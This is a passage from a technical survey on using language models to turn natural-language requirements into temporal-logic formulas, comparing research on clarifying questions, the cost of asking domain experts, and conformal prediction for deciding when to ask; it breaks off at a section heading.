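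Unlike real users, the participants could look up what each program should do, because their questionnaires included the tests that graded the final programs, with the expected outputs. But their answers also raised the score on an extended set of about 100 tests per problem, from 51.52% to 60.19%.

Most of the benefit also depended on showing the model how to write a good question. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-4 averaged 68.02% on four benchmarks without asking questions. With questions, its average rose to 75.75% when the prompts contained three worked examples, but only to 68.59% when they contained none. Engineers who adapt the method to formulas should include a few examples of a requirement, its conflicting formalizations and a good question about them.

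### Four forms of question

The same disagreement can reach the user in several forms. The table shows them for the lower end of the temperature range.

| Form | Question | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Which is correct, 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 or 33 < T ≤ 40? | Read logic |
| Back-translations | Which is correct, "at least 33°C and at most 40°C" or "above 33°C and at most 40°C"? | Spot a small difference between two similar sentences |
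| Concrete situation | May the machine accept a setting of exactly 33°C? | Judge one case |
| Disputed phrase | Does "within 33 to 40°C" include 33°C itself? | Decide what the words mean |

Formulas are exact, but they suit few users. *nl2spec* (2023), an early interactive tool for translating sentences into temporal logic, has users correct the translation part by part. This helps an expert fix one part without rewriting the whole formula, but a clinician would first have to learn the notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that students and researchers who already knew temporal logic still made mistakes about the meaning of *eventually* and *until*.

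Translating a formula into English doesn't necessarily make it easier to judge. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications for a game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time. Presenting the specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants also tended to approve the specifications, and when one allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

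This task was harder than choosing between two readings, because the participants had to think about every plan a specification allowed. But it resembles the common shortcut of showing the user one back-translation and asking, "Is this what you meant?" A user who tends to approve will accept a wrong formula. Showing two readings side by side is safer because the user can't agree with both.

A back-translation can lose the difference between two formulas, so its prompt must be written carefully. The prompt in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) requires the model to keep every symbol, give the exact numbers of every time interval, and neither add nor drop conditions. Its example of good wording is "between a and b time units from now", which is acceptable in a logic where time intervals always include their endpoints. For the temperature range, an engineer should also require the model to state whether each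 endpoint is included.

Questions about a concrete situation are the easiest for the user to answer. Liu and colleagues use them in their tool for Java assertions. When the test generator finds a case where two candidate assertions differ, the user decides whether the intended assertion holds in that case. The generator produces the case by running the program, so the user never has to judge a situation that couldn't occur.

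The experiments provide little evidence about human users, because software with access to the correct assertion simulated the user. Only nine cases from the main set of 416 tasks qualified for the test of this step. The tool chose correctly in all nine with one model and in seven with the other.

A question about the disputed phrase shows the author which words to change. It can also cover cases that a question about a single situation leaves out. For example, a clinician who permits 33°C hasn't said anything about 40°C. However, the author may see only one meaning in the phrase and not understand why anyone is asking. A good question can describe the situation first and then quote the words that caused the disagreement.

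### Choosing what to ask

Some situations resolve more of the disagreement than others. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose among them for Socrates, a tool that finds the program a user wants by asking multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a type of input and offers up to four outcomes. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? Every candidate program must match exactly one option.

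They score a question by the smallest share of candidates that any answer would eliminate. This equals one minus the share of candidates matching the most popular option. The table applies the score to the five sampled formulas for the temperature range, of which two were inclusive, two exclusive and one half-open.

| Question | Formulas behind each answer | Share certain to be eliminated |
|---|---|---|
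| Is exactly 37°C allowed? | Yes: 5, no: 0 | 0% |
| Is exactly 33°C allowed? | Yes: 2, no: 3 | 40% |
| Is exactly 40°C allowed? | Yes: 3, no: 2 | 40% |
| Which of 33°C and 40°C are allowed? | Both: 2, neither: 2, only 40°C: 1, only 33°C: 0 | 60% |

The last question settles both endpoints at once and offers a reading that none of the five formulas used. If the clinician chooses "only 33°C", the engineer learns that all five formulas missed the intended meaning. The engineer could not learn this by asking the clinician to choose among those formulas. Longer questions are harder to understand, so Barnaby and colleagues subtract a complexity penalty from the score.

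In tests of Socrates, people answered its questions 38% more accurately than those from earlier methods, which mostly asked users to give the correct output for specific inputs. Some of those inputs were complicated, such as photographs of many people, so the result doesn't imply that users would struggle when the input is a single temperature.

A witness for the whole dialysis machine could be just as complicated, because it may list values for all 85 variables. The engineer can shorten it by removing one variable at a time and using the solver to check whether any value of that variable would make the two formulas agree. If none would, the variable doesn't affect the disagreement and the question can leave it out. For the temperature range, this reduces the 85 values to one, T = 33.

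Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a commercial tool for AI-assisted programming that implements the whole process. The tool turns the difference between the top two groups of formalizations into a question. For a rule that the platform must "remove the record", the user chooses between deleting the record entirely and hiding it from users while keeping it for audits.

The user always chooses between keeping the requirement as it is (A) and changing it (B). This is quick to answer, but the user can't give a third reading or say that either is acceptable. The labels could also encourage people to choose A, since keeping the text seems safe. If the text then stays the same, the next engineer can still misread "remove". Adding "neither" and "both are acceptable" would avoid forcing a choice. The system should also record the answer in the requirement, even when the user picks A.

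Even when no formulas disagree, the same tool asks about behavior that the requirements allow or forbid. For example, it might ask whether the system may use cached data when fresh data is available. A language model selects the scenarios that seem surprising, because there are too many to show. Such questions can catch a wrong reading that every sample shares, which comparing formulas can't do. Kiro gives no figures for how often the questions find a real problem or how accurately users answer them.

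### The brake and the autopilot

Requirements about order in time are harder to turn into questions, because formulas can differ in ways that have nothing to do with what the author meant. Kang and colleagues (2026) discuss the requirement "if the pilot engages the manual brake, the system must disable the autopilot". Let "brake" mean that the brake is engaged and "off" mean that the autopilot is disabled. Suppose a model's formalizations fall into three groups:

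| Name | Formula | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| While engaged | always (brake → off) | Whenever the brake is engaged, the autopilot is off. |
| For good | always (brake → always off) | Once the brake is engaged, the autopilot stays off forever. |
| Until released | always (brake → (off until not brake)) | Whenever the brake is engaged, the autopilot is off until the pilot releases the brake. |

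The disagreement between "while engaged" and "for good" reflects a real ambiguity in the requirement. Suppose the pilot engages the brake, releases it and flies on with the autopilot running again. The "while engaged" reading allows this trace, but the "for good" reading forbids it. The engineer can therefore ask the user, "After the pilot releases the brake, may the autopilot be on again?" If the user answers yes, the engineer can rule out the "for good" reading.

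The answer also reveals that the requirement has no rule for how the autopilot comes back on. It could restart by itself as soon as the pilot releases the brake, or stay off until the pilot turns it on. The "while engaged" and "until released" formulas both permit either behavior, so comparing them would never reveal the omission. The user can notice it because the question describes a sequence of events, which prompts them to think about what happens next. The engineer then needs a new requirement about re-engagement, and probably a new variable for the pilot's command.

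"While engaged" and "until released" look like two ways of expressing the same rule, yet the solver reports that they differ. In standard temporal logic, "off until not brake" requires the release to happen eventually. The formula "until released" is therefore equivalent to "while engaged" plus an extra demand:

always (brake → off) ∧ always (brake → eventually not brake)

Whenever the brake is engaged, "until released" requires the autopilot to be off at that moment, because the release hasn't happened yet, and it requires a release later. Both parts of the combined formula therefore hold. Conversely, if both parts hold, the brake stays engaged from any such moment to its next release, and the first part keeps the autopilot off the whole time, as "until released" requires.

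The two formulas differ only on traces where the autopilot obeys the rule but the pilot at some point engages the brake and never releases it. Under "until released", these traces are violations, although the system has done nothing wrong. People who wrote or read the original sentence probably didn't take it to mean that the pilot must release the brake.

Asking the user about this difference would waste a question and might confuse them. The engineer can remove the difference by replacing *until* with *weak until*, which also allows the first condition to hold forever. The two formulas are then equivalent, and the solver puts them in one group. More generally, if the witness depends on something the requirement doesn't mention, such as whether the pilot ever releases the brake, the engineer should check the formula before asking the user.

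### How ClarifySTL finds and asks about defects

ClarifySTL, the tool by Fang and colleagues for requirements with exact times, combines a trained detector with questions based on several formulas. It deals with vagueness first and ambiguity second:

1. A detector looks for missing or imprecise times, numbers and conditions.
2. If it finds any, GPT-4o asks the user for the missing detail and adds the answer to the requirement. The detector then checks the new version, and this repeats until it finds nothing more.
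3. Another detector looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear pronoun or a time period with an unclear starting point.
4. If it finds any, GPT-4o writes several formulas, translates each into English, and reports how the translations differ from one another and from the requirement. It then asks a question based on that report.
5. GPT-4o adds the answer to the requirement, and the ambiguity detector checks it again.
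6. When neither detector finds a problem, a separately trained model writes the final formula.

To train and test the detectors, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite clear requirements to make them unclear. For example, it replaced a signal's name with "it", or moved "within the next 30 seconds" to a place where it was unclear when the 30 seconds began. Two people with experience in the logic checked that each ambiguous version had more than one plausible reading. The dataset contains 6,000 items for vagueness and 3,200 for ambiguity.

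The ambiguity detector classified 93.1% of its test items correctly. Three computer science students with basic training in the logic scored 72.0%, and five general models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored between 42.6% and 54.9%. If half the items were ambiguous, as the pairing of damaged and original sentences suggests, the general models did about as well as random guessing.

The detector had an advantage because GPT-4o created its training and test items in the same way, so the detector could learn the traces this kind of rewriting leaves. It was almost as accurate (92.5% and 91.2%) on ambiguous requirements that the researchers found in two existing benchmarks, but templates or language models had also produced most of the sentences in those benchmarks. Its accuracy on requirements written by practicing engineers could be much lower.

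### Which comparison produces better questions

The most useful result for a practitioner is about how the model should look for the disputed point. Three people with at least two years' experience in the logic judged whether each question identified the ambiguous part of the requirement, and the table gives the share that did. The last column shows results for the method ClarifySTL uses.

| Model | From the requirement alone | After comparing formulas | After comparing back-translations |
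|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 67.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 60.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.0% | 67.6% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 66.7% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.5% | 68.6% | 93.6% |

Students who wrote questions themselves identified the right part 76.6% of the time. All five models did worse than the students when given only the requirement, and better when they compared back-translations. Three formulas gave most of this improvement, and adding more eventually made the questions worse.

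A language model did the comparing in every column, so these figures don't show that back-translations are better than a solver. A solver would find the exact difference between two formulas, which the model could then put into words. Nobody has tested that combination against ClarifySTL's method, although it seems the natural next step for any logic that has an equivalence check.

The back-translations were mostly reliable. Two annotators found that GPT-4o's translations kept the overall meaning of the formula 95.2% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 14% of sets of three translations would contain at least one mistranslation. These errors may do little harm to the questions, since the share of correct questions fell only from 95.1% to 94.3% when the researchers included formulas they knew to be wrong.

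Fang and colleagues also gave the question writer 50 clear requirements, bypassing the detector. With GPT-4o, it produced no questions, correctly reporting no ambiguity for 48 requirements and giving an uncertain or invalid response for the other two. Across all five models, it produced only three questions in 250 attempts.

The question writer can therefore act as a second filter. If the detector wrongly flags a clear requirement, the back-translations will often agree, and the user won't be asked about it. However, fifty requirements are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 6%, and the sentences that the detector wrongly flags may be harder than those in the test.

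### Whether the questions improved the formulas

Ten researchers and graduate students with at least three years' experience in signal temporal logic answered ClarifySTL's questions. Three of them clarified each defective requirement, and 87.2% of pairs of answers led to matching formulas. On the DeepSTL benchmark, requirements took an average of 3.7 rounds of clarification. Replacing either question writer with a plain prompt raised the average to at least 6.0 and made the final formulas less accurate.

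The participants hadn't written the requirements, and the paper doesn't explain how they knew the intended meaning. Even an expert can't work out the missing number if the requirement is only that a signal "should decrease". People guessing separately would rarely choose the same number, so the high agreement suggests that the participants had some information about the intended answer. Like the participants in the ClarifyGPT study, they may have been better informed than a typical user.

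The experiment's main measure, formula accuracy, is the share of the reference formula's symbols that appear in the same position in the generated formula. ClarifySTL scored 67.1% on the DeepSTL benchmark and 70.7% on STL-DivEn. An earlier tool from the same group, which asks no questions, scored 52.8% and 57.2%. Removing either the vagueness stage or the ambiguity stage lowered ClarifySTL's score on DeepSTL to about 54%. This is better evidence that the questions helped than the comparison with the earlier tool, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

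The paper also claims that interactive methods in general beat direct translation, but its results support this on only one of the benchmarks. The table compares the formula accuracy of the same five general models when they translated directly and when they could ask questions first, with a single prompt replacing ClarifySTL's special components.

| Model | DeepSTL, direct | DeepSTL, with questions | STL-DivEn, direct | STL-DivEn, with questions |
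|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0% | 38.7% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 34.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 32.6% | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 45.7% | 55.4% | 54.7% |

All five models improved on DeepSTL and got worse on STL-DivEn. On STL-DivEn, their formulas also gave the same verdict as the reference on sample signals less often, by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, so the decline isn't just a side effect of comparing symbols.

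Poor questions are a likely cause. Without ClarifySTL's method, fewer than half of the models' questions about ambiguity identified the right part of the requirement, and the answers to the rest may have added text that misled the translator. Mu and colleagues saw a similar failure in GPT-Engineer, which asked three needless questions about a clear programming task and then got it wrong, although the same model had solved it without asking. These results are a reason to compare formulas produced with and without questions before assuming that a dialogue helps.

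### Formalizing and checking again after the answer

Even a good answer doesn't guarantee a correct formula, as ClarifySTL's own main example shows. The original requirement is that during 10–150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, then signal x₂ "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". ClarifySTL asks what value x₂ should decrease, and the user replies 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user replies that they start the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The detectors find no further problems, and the system produces this formula:

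eventually[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → always[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)

The numbers in brackets are seconds, counted from the moment the formula applies. Both operators count from time zero because neither is inside the other. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the user wants a limit on x₂ from 100 to 130 seconds. The user answered the question correctly, but the translated formula doesn't reflect the answer. It limits x₂ from 0 to 30 seconds, before x₁ exceeds 0.2.

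Putting one operator inside the other would fix the starting point:

always[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2 → always[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5))

This version still isn't quite right, because it starts a new 30-second period at every moment when x₁ is above 0.2, whereas the user wanted only the first period. It also keeps a second mistake. The clarified sentence says that x₂ will "decrease 0.5", which most readers would take as a fall of 0.5, but the formula requires x₂ to be below 0.5. A signal that falls from 2.0 to 1.5 fits that reading of the sentence but violates the formula. The question about what value x₂ should decrease was unclear, so the answer introduced a new ambiguity, which the detectors missed.

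There are two ways to use an answer. The system can keep the existing formulas that agree with it and discard the others, as Liu and colleagues do. This requires no new translation, so it can't introduce a new mistake, but it works only if one of the existing formulas is right. Otherwise, someone has to rewrite the requirement and formalize it again, as ClarifySTL does. The new sentence then needs the same checks as the old one:

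1. Store the situation from the question together with the user's verdict.
2. Add the answer to the requirement, and show the user the old and new wording side by side.
3. Generate several new formalizations and test whether they are equivalent.
4. Test the chosen formula against every stored situation.
5. If it gives the wrong verdict, correct the formula without asking the user again.

Step 4 would have caught the mistake in ClarifySTL's example. Suppose the question had described a case where x₂ is low for the first 30 seconds, x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, and x₂ is too high at 110 seconds. The user would have said that this breaks the rule. The final formula permits it, so an automatic test would have rejected the formula without further work from the user.

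When VERIMED rewrote requirements without a user, agreement between the new formulas showed only that the new wording led the model to one reading. If the formulas also match the user's stored verdict in every situation the user has judged, that is some evidence that the reading is the one the user wanted. The evidence covers only those situations, so if the formulas disagree again, the user needs to judge a new one.

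## What questions cost users and when to ask

Storing a user's verdicts saves asking the same thing twice, but the first question still has a price, and the minutes spent answering it may be the smallest part. An engineer deciding whether to ask should count five costs:

| Cost | Example for the dialysis machine | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | A clinician reads the requirement and judges a setting of 33°C | Task time and mental effort of 15 programmers |
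| Interruption | The question arrives in the middle of other work | How often coding agents and users stop each other, but not the time lost |
| Finding the person who knows | The engineer has to find out who set the limit and why | Apparently nothing |
| Fatigue from false alarms | After ten needless questions, the clinician skims the next one | The share of needless questions, but not their effect on people |
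| Wrong answers | The clinician misreads the question or accepts the first reading shown | Error rates in small experiments |

### Time, effort and wrong answers

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, timed people who answered questions. Their tool, TiCoder, shows a programmer a test for a function that doesn't exist yet, such as whether it should accept the text "aa_bb_cc", then discards every candidate program that conflicts with the answer. Fifteen programmers did three small tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, they had to find the correct program, if there was one, among up to five suggestions. One assistant asked nothing, one asked them to approve or reject the results of two tests, and one asked them to supply the results themselves.

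| | No questions | Approve or reject | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, but only approve-or-reject questions significantly improved correctness. The differences in time weren't significant, and having fewer programs to read probably made up for the time spent answering. But a clinician wouldn't otherwise read any formulas, so answering a question about one only adds time.

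The form of the question strongly affected how often users answered wrongly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right result is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

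They also warn that people might have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it, though participants did reject two wrong results in another task. People in Siu and colleagues' experiment tended to approve faulty specifications, and users could similarly accept whichever reading comes first. An engineer can test for this by randomizing the order. A careful user will then choose the first of two readings about half the time, and one who chooses it 30 times out of 40 is probably not reading the questions.

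### How often deployed agents ask

The largest record of questions to real users comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company, the study found that on the most complex tasks the agent asked a question in 16.4% of turns and the user interrupted in 7.1%, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages.

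The agent stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13% of its stops, compared with 35% to offer a choice between approaches. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and a choice between approaches can stem from an ambiguous requirement, so the share of stops caused by unclear requests could be higher. Anthropic also cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

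*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers recorded, mostly with Claude Code. The agents rarely stopped to ask questions. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and objected to their output in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Many of those objections must concern ordinary bugs, so the figure doesn't show how many a question would have prevented.

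How much a question disrupts users depends on what they are doing when it arrives. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so the user is often still watching. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for the user to have moved on to something else. Formalizing a whole requirements document is more like these long turns, so a question halfway through either pulls an expert away from other work or leaves the system waiting.

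### A rule for asking

Suppose the default reading is right with probability p, and a wrong formula costs L minutes of later rework. Using the default without asking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If the user answers correctly with probability a, and the question costs c minutes in total, asking has an expected cost of (1 − a)L + c. Asking is cheaper when:

(a − p)L > c

The table shows this calculation for a user who is right 95% of the time, when a wrong formula wastes 600 minutes and a question takes five.

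| | Default right 80% of the time | Default right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rework without asking | 120 min | 18 min |
| Expected rework after asking | 30 min | 30 min |
| Gain from the answer | 90 min | −12 min |
| Gain after the cost of the question | 85 min | −17 min |

In the second case, asking a question does harm even if answering takes no time or effort, because the engineer replaces a default that is right 97% of the time with an answer that is right 95% of the time.

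The harm comes from following the answer blindly. Suppose there are two readings, the user is equally likely to err whichever is correct, and the user contradicts a default that had a 97% chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, the default still has a 63% chance of being right, so the engineer should keep it for now and ask someone else. If a second person independently contradicts it too, that chance falls to 8%, and the engineer should change the formula.

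With these figures, asking is worthwhile whenever the default is right less than about 94% of the time. Raising L to 6,000 minutes moves that threshold only to 94.9%, and it can't exceed 95%, the user's own accuracy, however large L is. For a requirement where a mistake could injure a patient, getting more accurate answers therefore helps more than asking more questions. If a clearer question or a second expert raises accuracy to 99%, asking about a default that is right 97% of the time saves 12 minutes on average and takes five.

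The share of samples that agree is a poor estimate of p. In the *SCP-NL2TL* experiments, GPT-5.2 translated each instruction into signal temporal logic five times. When the translations disagreed, 77.8% were not equivalent to the benchmark's reference formula, and even when they agreed, 37.5% were not. Some of these mismatches may be legitimate readings, because the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting references. For a safer estimate, a team can take requirements from its own project whose meaning users have already confirmed and count how often the model's default formula matched.

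### Choosing which questions to ask

Like Barnaby and colleagues' tool Socrates, TiCoder favors questions that remove many candidates whatever the answer. It gives the highest score to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates evenly. Three such questions can narrow eight candidates to one.

This score ignores consequences, which the asking rule can supply. Suppose the user is again right 95% of the time and each question costs five minutes:

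| Question | Default right | Rework if wrong | Gain after the cost of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the range include 33°C? | 60% | 60 min | 16 min |
| Does the range limit the setting or the measured temperature? | 80% | 600 min | 85 min |

The second question should come first, although its readings are less evenly balanced.

Many candidate questions aren't worth asking. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that filters them for programming tasks. A model proposes questions in repeated rounds and writes two plausible answers to each. The tool drops a question if it doesn't concern the program's behavior, or if the model can quote a passage that already answers it. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. The tool runs all six on the same inputs and keeps the question only if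 the two groups give different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in a group must agree for its result to count, so a bug in one program can't make the tool keep a useless question.

The table compares this with other methods on ClarifyCodeBench, where each method could ask up to five questions per task. The figures are averages over four models.

| Method | Questions that were needed | Needed questions that it asked |
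|---|---|---|
| The model decides by itself | 42% | 19% |
| A second agent reviews the decision | 33% | 24% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

ClarifyGPT asked roughly six questions for every needed one, which suggests that relying only on disagreement between programs produces many false alarms. CONTRA asked roughly two for every needed one, but still missed 62% of the needed questions. Some of the questions counted as needless may have been sensible ones that the benchmark's annotators didn't anticipate. No people answered the questions, so the experiment can't show when users lose patience.

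The same filter is simpler for formal specifications. The model formalizes the requirement once under each possible answer, and a solver checks whether the formulas are equivalent. If they are, the answer can't affect the specification and the engineer can drop the question. The check relies on accurate translations, so repeating them is still worthwhile.

### Batching and stopping

Sending questions in batches reduces interruptions, and the evidence from coding agents favors asking early. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents asking all their questions before coding with agents alternating between questions and coding. Both models tested understood the requirements better and built better software when they asked first. The comparison didn't cover the client's time, but one early conversation also seems easier on the client than repeated interruptions.

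When questions are sent in a large batch, one answer can make others pointless. CONTRA reviews its remaining questions after every answer. This step, together with the five-question limit, raised the share of needed questions from 22% to 45%. A compromise is to send independent questions together and hold back any that depend on an earlier answer. In the autopilot example, the engineer should first ask whether the autopilot may be on again after the pilot releases the brake. How the autopilot restarts matters only if the answer is yes.

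Batches should also group questions by who can answer them, so that a clinician gets the questions about treatment and an electrical engineer gets the ones about sensors. One question can sometimes settle several requirements. For example, asking whether all ranges in the dialysis document include their endpoints could replace a separate question about each range. The solver must still check the result, because if they all do, the two limits on air volume contradict each other at a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.

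Questioning should stop when no remaining question is worth the user's effort. Stopping early can leave needed questions unasked. The questions that passed all of CONTRA's filters included 50% of the needed ones, but the tool asked only 38% of them before it stopped. The right moment also depends on the user. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, conversations with precise users were short and productive, while those with vague users went on for many rounds and yielded little. Users who changed their minds often revealed new requirements late. If two or three answers in a row settle nothing, trying another form of question or another person is probably better than continuing. A second session makes sense for someone who revises earlier answers.

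### A document with 200 requirements

The following example shows how the costs add up. All its inputs are assumptions:

- The system flags 40 of 200 requirements, or 20%, close to the 19% that VERIMED flagged.
- Twenty of the flags are real ambiguities and 20 are false alarms. The system misses another ten ambiguities.
- The default reading is right for 60% of the ambiguous requirements and 99% of the clear ones.
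- The expert is right 95% of the time, a question costs five minutes, and a wrong formula costs 600.

Under the asking rule, a question about an ambiguous requirement avoids an average of 210 minutes of rework, and a question about a clear requirement causes 24. The table compares three plans. In the third plan, an engineer spends two minutes reviewing each flag before anyone contacts the expert. This review removes 15 false alarms, but it also removes one real ambiguity by mistake.

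| Plan | Questions | Expert's time | Rework avoided | Rework caused | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every requirement | 200 | 1,000 min | 6,300 min | 4,080 min | 1,220 min |
| Ask about every flag | 40 | 200 min | 4,200 min | 480 min | 3,520 min |
| Screen the flags, then ask | 24 | 120 min | 3,990 min | 120 min | 3,670 min |

When the expert answers every flag, wrong answers to needless questions do more harm than all the time spent answering. The engineer can reduce this harm by not changing a clear sentence after only one surprising answer. Screening helps slightly in this case, but it would have been worse than asking about every flag if the engineer had screened out two real ambiguities instead of one.

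Fatigue could matter more than any of this. If the false alarms make the expert careless and accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the net gain from asking about every flag drops from 3,520 minutes to 1,120. If each interruption also adds ten minutes, asking 40 questions separately adds 400 minutes, twice the answering time, while asking them in four batches of ten adds only 40.

### Setting an error rate with conformal prediction

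Instead of putting a price on each mistake, an engineer can choose an acceptable error rate and let the number of questions follow from it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, does this with examples whose right answers people have already labeled. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model list several possible next actions and assign a confidence to each. Applied to formalizations with a 10% error rate, the procedure would be:

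1. Collect 99 requirements and have experts mark the right reading of each.
2. For each one, record 1 minus the model's confidence in the right reading. A high score means that the model was confident in something else.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new requirement, keep every reading with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.
5. If one reading remains, use it. If several remain, ask the user to choose.

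Suppose the model gives the inclusive temperature range a confidence of 0.55, the exclusive range 0.35 and the half-open range 0.10. The first two pass the threshold, so the system asks. If the confidences had been 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, it would have used the inclusive range without asking.

The method works because the score of a new requirement from the same source as the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right reading passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but a worse model leaves more readings to choose from and asks more questions. Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot, with a target of 85%, needed human help in 67% of trials with the model PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. Another robot, which sorted toy food in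 several steps, asked for help at least once in 92% of trials to reach a target of only 75%.

Labeling examples also takes time. The researchers labeled 400 single-step examples in about an hour and a half, or 14 seconds each. If a clinician needed five minutes per requirement, 400 would take 33 hours. Few projects have that many comparable requirements, and a small set limits how low an error rate the method can certify. With 64 labeled requirements, the lowest is 1 in 65, about 1.5%.

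### Help rates for temporal logic

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KnowNo's approach to translate robot instructions into temporal logic. The system builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it samples GPT-4o ten times and uses the share of replies giving each option as its confidence in that option. If more than one option passes the threshold, it repeats the step with a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps the options that pass with both models. It asks the user only if several remain.

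| Target success rate | Success, one model | Formulas needing the user | Success, two models | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.3% | 30% | 94.4% | 0% |
| 97% | 97.0% | 36% | 96.8% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 98.2% | 36.5% | 99.2% | 4% |

Success was close to the target in every case, and the second model eliminated the need for nearly all the questions to the user. In a separate test, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent reply, without any help, gave a success rate of 87.4%. With one model and a target of 95%, taking five replies per step instead of ten raised the share of formulas needing the user's help from 30% to 58%.

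The guarantee holds only if users always pick the right option when it is on the list and new instructions resemble the labeled ones. If users got one in 20 of the assisted formulas wrong, the single-model system with a 99% target would lose almost two percentage points of success. When Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the two-model system on delivery tasks and tested it on others, such as communication and exploration, success at the 99% target fell to 84.5%, but the share of formulas needing the user rose only from 4% to 6%. An engineer therefore can't rely on a rise in questions to show that the requirements have changed in kind.

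Ambiguous requirements also make it harder to define success. One instruction tells a robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass. The delivery could happen at any time, or only after the robot reaches the street. The researchers labeled the first reading as correct because it was what they meant, so the second counts as an error. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the person who labels the examples interprets such instructions differently from the person who later uses the system. An engineer who calibrates on colleagues' readings of the dialysis requirements would get a guarantee about those colleagues' choices, which may not match what the clinicians meant.

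*SCP-NL2TL* guarantees a limit on the share of all instructions for which the system accepts a wrong formula, and withholds any formula that appears unreliable. With a limit of 10%, it accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic, leaving about two thirds for a person. Because the limit applies to all instructions, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding it. Keeping errors to at most 10% of the accepted formulas would require a stricter limit, which would probably leave even more requirements for a person.

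### The time of domain experts

The largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't measure how long domain experts take to answer questions about real safety requirements. TiCoder timed programmers working on short functions, and they could ask the researchers what a task meant. The hour and a half of labeling for KnowNo covered scenarios the researchers had designed themselves. A clinician who is asked about the dialysis machine may have to look up a standard, consult the manufacturer or wait for a colleague, so a question that would otherwise take five minutes can take a week.

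A project can collect the missing figures from its own questions by recording how long the expert took to open each one, how long they spent on it, and whether they had to consult a document or another person. Sending a sample of the questions to a second expert, who doesn't see the first expert's answers, would give a rough check on accuracy. If two experts err independently and each is right 95% of the time, they should agree on about 90% of questions with two options. A much lower rate would mean that the questions are unclear or that the experts read the requirement differently.

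## Choosing a formula when nobody answers

Sometimes no expert is available, for example because the person who wrote the requirement has left the company or because the translation happens inside software that must respond within seconds. An engineer with several conflicting formalizations then has four options. The table applies each option to the five sampled formulas for the dialysis temperature range, of which two were inclusive, two exclusive and one half-open.

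| Option | Result for the temperature range | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Take the largest group of equivalent formulas | A tie between inclusive and exclusive | The model's default reading may be wrong |
| Have a model choose | Whichever range the model favors | The choosing model may share the same default |
| Abstain | No formula | The requirement stays unverified |
| Choose the side where an error is harmless | Exclusive | The strict formula may forbid something the machine needs |

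### Taking the most common formula

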